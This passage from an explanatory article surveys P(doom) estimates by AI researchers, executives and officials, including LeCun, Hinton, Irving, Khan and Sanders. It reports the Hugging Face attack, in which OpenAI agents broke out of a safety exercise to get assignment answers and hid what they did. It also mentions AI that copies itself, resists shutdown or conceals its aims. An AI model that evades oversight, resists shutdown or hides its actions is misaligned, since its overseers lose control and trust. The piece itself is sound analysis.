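LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has been the most prominent scientist to dismiss the risk. In June 2023, a Fortune headline quoted him calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and cited a poll in which almost half of chief executives feared that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. By April 2024 he had put the probability below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid wiping us out.

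LeCun bases this on the view that the urge to dominate comes from evolution among social animals, and that a machine will not acquire it merely by becoming clever. He argues that engineers choose the goals of the systems they build and can add limits, as they do with other dangerous machines. He also doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level AI. Critics answer that an AI could be dangerous without an urge to dominate, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off. They add that current training methods do not let engineers choose goals reliably. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this last point, since nobody had asked the agents to attack outside systems, but it is not evidence that they wanted power.

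In September 2026 LeCun, who had by then left Meta and founded AMI Labs, told Axios that any estimate was a wild guess but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much looser claim than his earlier one. Someone who gives nuclear war a 5% chance could agree with it and still put P(doom) at 0.5%, fifty times LeCun's earlier ceiling. He may not have changed his mind, since he was making a comparison, not revising his number.

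Andreessen, whose figure is 0%, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He does not run a lab. The public list dates his figure to 19 June 2024, but that is the day an editor consulted the New Yorker article it came from, which was published that March.

A literal zero is a stronger claim than any other in the table. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Zero times anything is zero, so a person who truly held 0% would have no reason to raise that estimate even if an AI seized a country's power grid. Andreessen presumably means that the chance is too small to bother with. He has a financial motive to say so, just as critics suspect the laboratories of having a motive to say the opposite.

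### Whether anyone can estimate it

Hinton gives a figure of 10% to 20%, but his comments support Altman's reason for refusing to give one. Asked about his figure, Hinton told CNN that people who state such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

In a question-and-answer session with the AI evaluator METR in June 2024, Hinton said his independent impression was above 50% and that he reached 10–20% only after allowing for other people's opinions. Adjusting for the views of equally informed colleagues is reasonable, but it makes his published range partly a summary of what they think, and so weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be.

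Shendruk goes further than Altman and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because there are no past cases to count. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She also thinks averaging the forecasts doesn't help, because an average of baseless numbers is baseless too. She is right that averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares.

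The economist Tim Harford doubts that the numbers are useful even as guesses. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he starts with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting testable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. This method is of little use for a prediction that everyone will die. Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. An accurate forecast can also miss what matters. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought hard about what form it would take, so even a perfect figure would not have helped them anticipate the laptop.

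One objection is that leaders who decline to give a number still have to estimate the risk. Altman says that OpenAI is not taking a 10% risk of killing everyone. He can only know that if he has some idea of how large the risk is and has concluded that it is below 10%. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it. Deciding whether that case is credible enough requires a judgement about probability, even if nobody states a percentage.

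Vague words also hide disagreement. In his account of Tetlock, Harford gives the made-up forecast that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which sounds authoritative but can never be wrong. "Very low" has the same problem, because one listener will hear one in a million and another 3%, and if nothing happens Altman will have been right either way. Pichai's "pretty high" and Altman's "very low" sound like opposites, but the two men could hold the same overall figure if Pichai trusts humanity to rally.

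How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Anything from 1% to 20% justifies spending heavily on safety research, so the exact figure doesn't matter for that purpose. Whether to halt development altogether is a closer call, because a halt would also delay medicines and other benefits. The difference between 1% and 20% could decide that question, but the evidence is too thin to tell the two apart. Harford's point about the mainframes still applies. Two people who both say 10% may want different policies if one fears engineered viruses and the other fears an AI that escapes its makers' control.

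### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys show how far the leaders' figures differ from those of other informed people. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the most detailed surveys, asking 169 experts in AI and forecasting for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Shendruk reports that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median, at 4.75%.

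A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave high figures. If eight people out of ten say 5% and two say 50%, the mean is 14% and the median is 5%. A journalist can therefore accurately quote either figure, depending on whether they want to alarm or calm readers. The survey's organisers warned of signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters". The results are also dated, since the participants answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems or solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

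In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a newer project that Tetlock helps to run, AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill one person in ten worldwide. The smaller disasters should happen often enough for people to check the forecasts without a long wait. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including war and disease, at 8.5% by 2050.

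Those figures show a disagreement with Hubinger that differences in definitions or deadlines can't explain. He puts the chance that everyone dies at "more than 10%". AIRO's forecasters put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies at less than half that, even though their forecast covers about 14 more years. Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so if the forecasters are consistent, their figure for extinction can be no higher.

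Hubinger may still be right. A good record of forecasting billion-pound losses would be weak evidence of accuracy about takeovers if the two have different causes, and an AI that concealed its aims until it could win would leave few small disasters to learn from. It is also somewhat awkward to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. But AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, unlike Altman's "very low", can be tested within years.

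### Whether executives understate their fears

Coxon had worked at Altman's company, and his account implies that the people in charge are more frightened than they tell the press. His post about what they "earnestly believe" came less than six weeks after Altman called the odds very low. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a person can earnestly believe that something with a 1% chance could happen, but they differ greatly in tone.

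Some evidence supports his view. Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that concern there tended to rise with seniority. Altman is plainly careful about how he sounds. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* on 2 September 2026, shortly before he addressed G20 technology ministers. On stage, he said that OpenAI did not want to "fall into doomerism". His language has also become milder since 2023, while his company's value has grown to $730 billion.

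But he gave Axios a reason for being calmer that has nothing to do with investors: AI "has gone better than people thought it was going to go". In the same interview he said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he were trying to reassure people. A week later he acknowledged to Fortune that AI could escape human control (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*), and he called a share offering "ill-timed" while safety concerns were so serious.

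The claim that lab leaders soften their views in public is weak for the industry as a whole. Amodei says 25% in public, and Christiano told an audience that AI was the most likely thing to kill them. If they are softening their views, their private figures must be very high. The claim is plausible but unproven for Altman, who has made it hard to test by calling the risk "very low" instead of giving a number. If he had said 1% in July, a leaked email in which he put it at 10% would contradict him, but "very low" could honestly describe either figure.

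## What public officials have said

Few public officials have given a P(doom) figure of their own. The clearest case is Lina Khan, who said about 15% in 2023 while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The public list that misdates Legg's figure names 39 people, none of them an elected politician. Most officials who discuss the danger describe it in words or quote someone else's number.

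| Speaker | Post at the time | Date | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | Chair, FTC | November 2023 | *Hard Fork* podcast | About 15% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | Published 1 March 2026 | *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast | Declined to give a number |
| John Ratcliffe | Director, CIA | 30 June 2026 | Amazon Web Services summit, Washington | AI is "akin to digital nuclear weapons" |
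| Bernie Sanders | US senator | 3 September 2026 | Post on X | Ban superintelligence; no figure of his own |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer, Pentagon | 10 September 2026 | Defence industry conference, Washington | Fear of AI is a "doom loop" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, Resolution (a research organisation) | 3 October 2026 | Essay in Time | About 50% |

### Lina Khan

Khan was still running the FTC, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, when the hosts of *Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast, asked for her P(doom). She said that as an optimist she would lean towards the low end, and gave a figure of about 15% without giving a time frame. Her figure was within the 10–25% range that Amodei, who is known for his warnings, had given the month before, and was three times the median answer in that year's survey of AI researchers.

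The public list gives no date for her figure and describes her as the former chair, so a reader could easily take it for a private citizen's opinion. The figure is mainly of interest because she was the head of a federal agency when she gave it.

Khan seems not to have revised the number. *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026) is a long interview, recorded on 14 July 2026, in which neither Khan nor Krugman mentioned extinction or loss of control. She talked about cloud companies that also own AI models, scammers who clone a grandchild's voice, and algorithms that help landlords fix prices. Krugman, an economist, was asking about competition, so her silence on extinction is weak evidence of whether she still believes in the 15%.

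The interview shows what the FTC had been studying under her, and none of that work would have helped her much in judging whether AI might kill everyone. Her figure is better evidence of what a senior official was willing to say in 2023 than of the size of the risk. Her policies also don't obviously follow from the figure. She told Krugman that openly available models are good for competition, while Irving has pointed to capable open models as a gap in the defences against misuse.

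### Figures from before and after office

The same list describes Christiano by his former government post, but he published his 2023 figures about a year before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also introduces him as the former head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's later name. That is correct, but he was a company board member when he gave his 2026 estimates, and the US government has never adopted any of his numbers.

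Musk is hard to classify as a public official or a business leader. When he gave Joe Rogan and Ted Cruz his figures in early 2025, he was a temporary government employee leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. But he had been saying much the same as a businessman since 2024, and his government job had nothing to do with estimating the danger from AI.

Irving is the most useful of these cases because an interviewer asked him for a number while he was in government and he volunteered one after he left. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), he said that current methods would not make AI safe to "a lot of nines". Engineers count reliability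 in nines, so 90% is one nine and 99% is two.

The host, Nathan Labenz, tried to derive a P(doom) from this, suggesting that if the methods offer only one nine of reliability (90%), the risk must be at least 10%. Irving declined to answer, saying that as a civil servant he did not give numbers.

Labenz's arithmetic was questionable. Irving's remarks allowed for close to two nines (99%) of reliability, which would put the minimum risk nearer 1%. Labenz also acknowledged that some failures would fall short of doom.

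Irving explained in the same interview why adding safeguards may not help much. The methods that companies use could all fail "for the same essential reason". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single flaw defeats them all, which is no better than having one safeguard.

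### Irving's 50%

By October Irving had left the institute and was chief scientist of Resolution, which he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He argued that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later, and called for an immediate pause in AI development.

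The public list dates Irving's figure to 15 October, 12 days after the essay, and cites a post on X. It also adds the condition that somebody builds superintelligence, while the essay's sentence reads more like an overall forecast. The two versions are equivalent only if Irving is nearly sure that superintelligence is coming.

He wrote that he was "not claiming precision". He gave the 50% figure to express his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it does not by itself imply 50%. Suppose there are three such disputes, all independent, and each has a 50% chance of turning out badly. If everyone dies only when all three turn out badly, the risk is 12.5%. If any one of them is enough, the risk is 87.5%. The result depends on how the disputes combine,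 and experts disagree about that too.

One of the disputes dates back to Irving's time at OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei argued about it in 2018 or 2019. Irving recalls Amodei arguing that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour will keep behaving well as it becomes more capable. Irving expects a sharp change somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence, and developers have no data from beyond that point.

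Irving gave an example from DeepMind, where his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered the questions properly but readily wrote viciously racist poems. The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalise better. Irving accepted that they may, but thought companies were relying too heavily on generalisation.

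Leaving government did not necessarily make him more pessimistic, because he had already described the danger while in office. In March he told The Cognitive Revolution that developers using current methods could not be confident of success until after the event. His job stopped him from giving a number, so a collection of numerical estimates alone would omit what he said in office.

### Members of Congress

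Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cites Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and has not given his own. Neither his citation nor Musk's agreement with Hinton adds an independent opinion.

On 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his call for a pause on advanced AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-sponsored the bill. It would direct the government to work with other countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence, though Sanders had not yet released the full text.

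He wrote that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful, an argument that does not need a probability. He also mentioned the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing.

The word "losing" is the weak point in Sanders's sentence because it goes further than what Altman and Hubinger conceded. Altman has said that AI could escape human control, and Hubinger called the risk from existing models low. Both were conceding a danger from future systems. The attack supports Sanders better than their admissions do, because the agents in it did act against their instructions.

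Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the September warnings to press for a bill requiring a kill switch, a way to shut down an AI system. Such a requirement, too, can be sensible whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A kill switch would be most useful against a system that stays on the computers where its owners installed it, but the scenarios Axios described that week include an AI that copies itself and resists attempts to turn it off.

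Other members of Congress have asked about the risk without giving a figure of their own. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has spoken of catastrophic risk, but the percentage given on his podcast in March 2025 was Musk's. On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable, where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

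Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI was going to kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Crane had not asked for a probability, and Atkinson's answer is consistent with anything from zero to a substantial risk. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more pessimistic about Congress than about the technology. He had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

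### The CIA and the Pentagon

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the latest AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). His comparison had little to do with AI escaping control.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Ratcliffe was talking about rivals who are also pursuing AI, although out of context his remark could pass for an extinction warning. It also reported that he promised to reorganise the CIA so that it could adopt the technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) sought the audience's help in competing with those rivals, telling them that he seldom speaks in public and was doing so because they had a key part in American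 innovation.

A war fought with such weapons could still be an existential catastrophe, but Ratcliffe did not say how likely that was. The nuclear comparison also does not settle which policy to adopt, since governments responded to the atomic bomb both by building more bombs and by negotiating treaties. Ratcliffe wants America to move faster, while Sanders wants an international ban.

Two days after Coxon's post, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about putting 40% of Americans out of work and destroying humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quoted him as saying that people's fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and contact with the government could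 reduce the harms.

Michael explained why people are afraid, but not whether they are right to be. He did not dispute Hubinger's 10% or give a lower figure, and the only percentage he mentioned was about jobs. LeCun also dismisses the danger, but he gave reasons. Markets are a plausible remedy for faults that drive customers away, but a much weaker one for a single accident that kills them.

Michael also had reasons to be impatient with warnings from Anthropic's staff. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company, which wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models, and he was moving the department's classified work to other suppliers. In the same appearance he said the Pentagon needed to use AI "in an unconstrained way". None of this makes him wrong about the risk, and Coxon had already left Anthropic.

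### Why officials borrow numbers

The reason Irving gave was that he thought a civil servant should not state such figures. Other likely reasons are a matter of interpretation.

Journalists rarely ask public officials for a P(doom) figure. Even on Capitol Hill, the reporter who wanted a percentage asked Altman rather than an official. Khan gave a number because two podcast hosts asked for one, and there is no sign that she had planned to.

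When officials state a number, they can also expect to be asked what the government is doing about it. If Irving had said 50% while he was at the institute, reporters would have asked ministers why companies could choose whether to submit their models for testing, and the question would have been fair. In September Manx Radio carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest Claude model before release. Khan was less likely to face such questions, because people didn't expect a competition regulator to prevent human extinction.

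Sanders avoids much of this by quoting Hinton. He gets the authority of a Nobel laureate, and if the estimate is badly wrong, the error is Hinton's. Any number would be awkward for an official in Michael's position. Even 1% would sound alarming from a department that wants unconstrained use of AI, and 0% would be impossible to defend.

Another explanation is that many officials have probably never formed an estimate. Crane, for example, may have wanted to know the answer when he asked the panel whether the country was engineering its own destruction.
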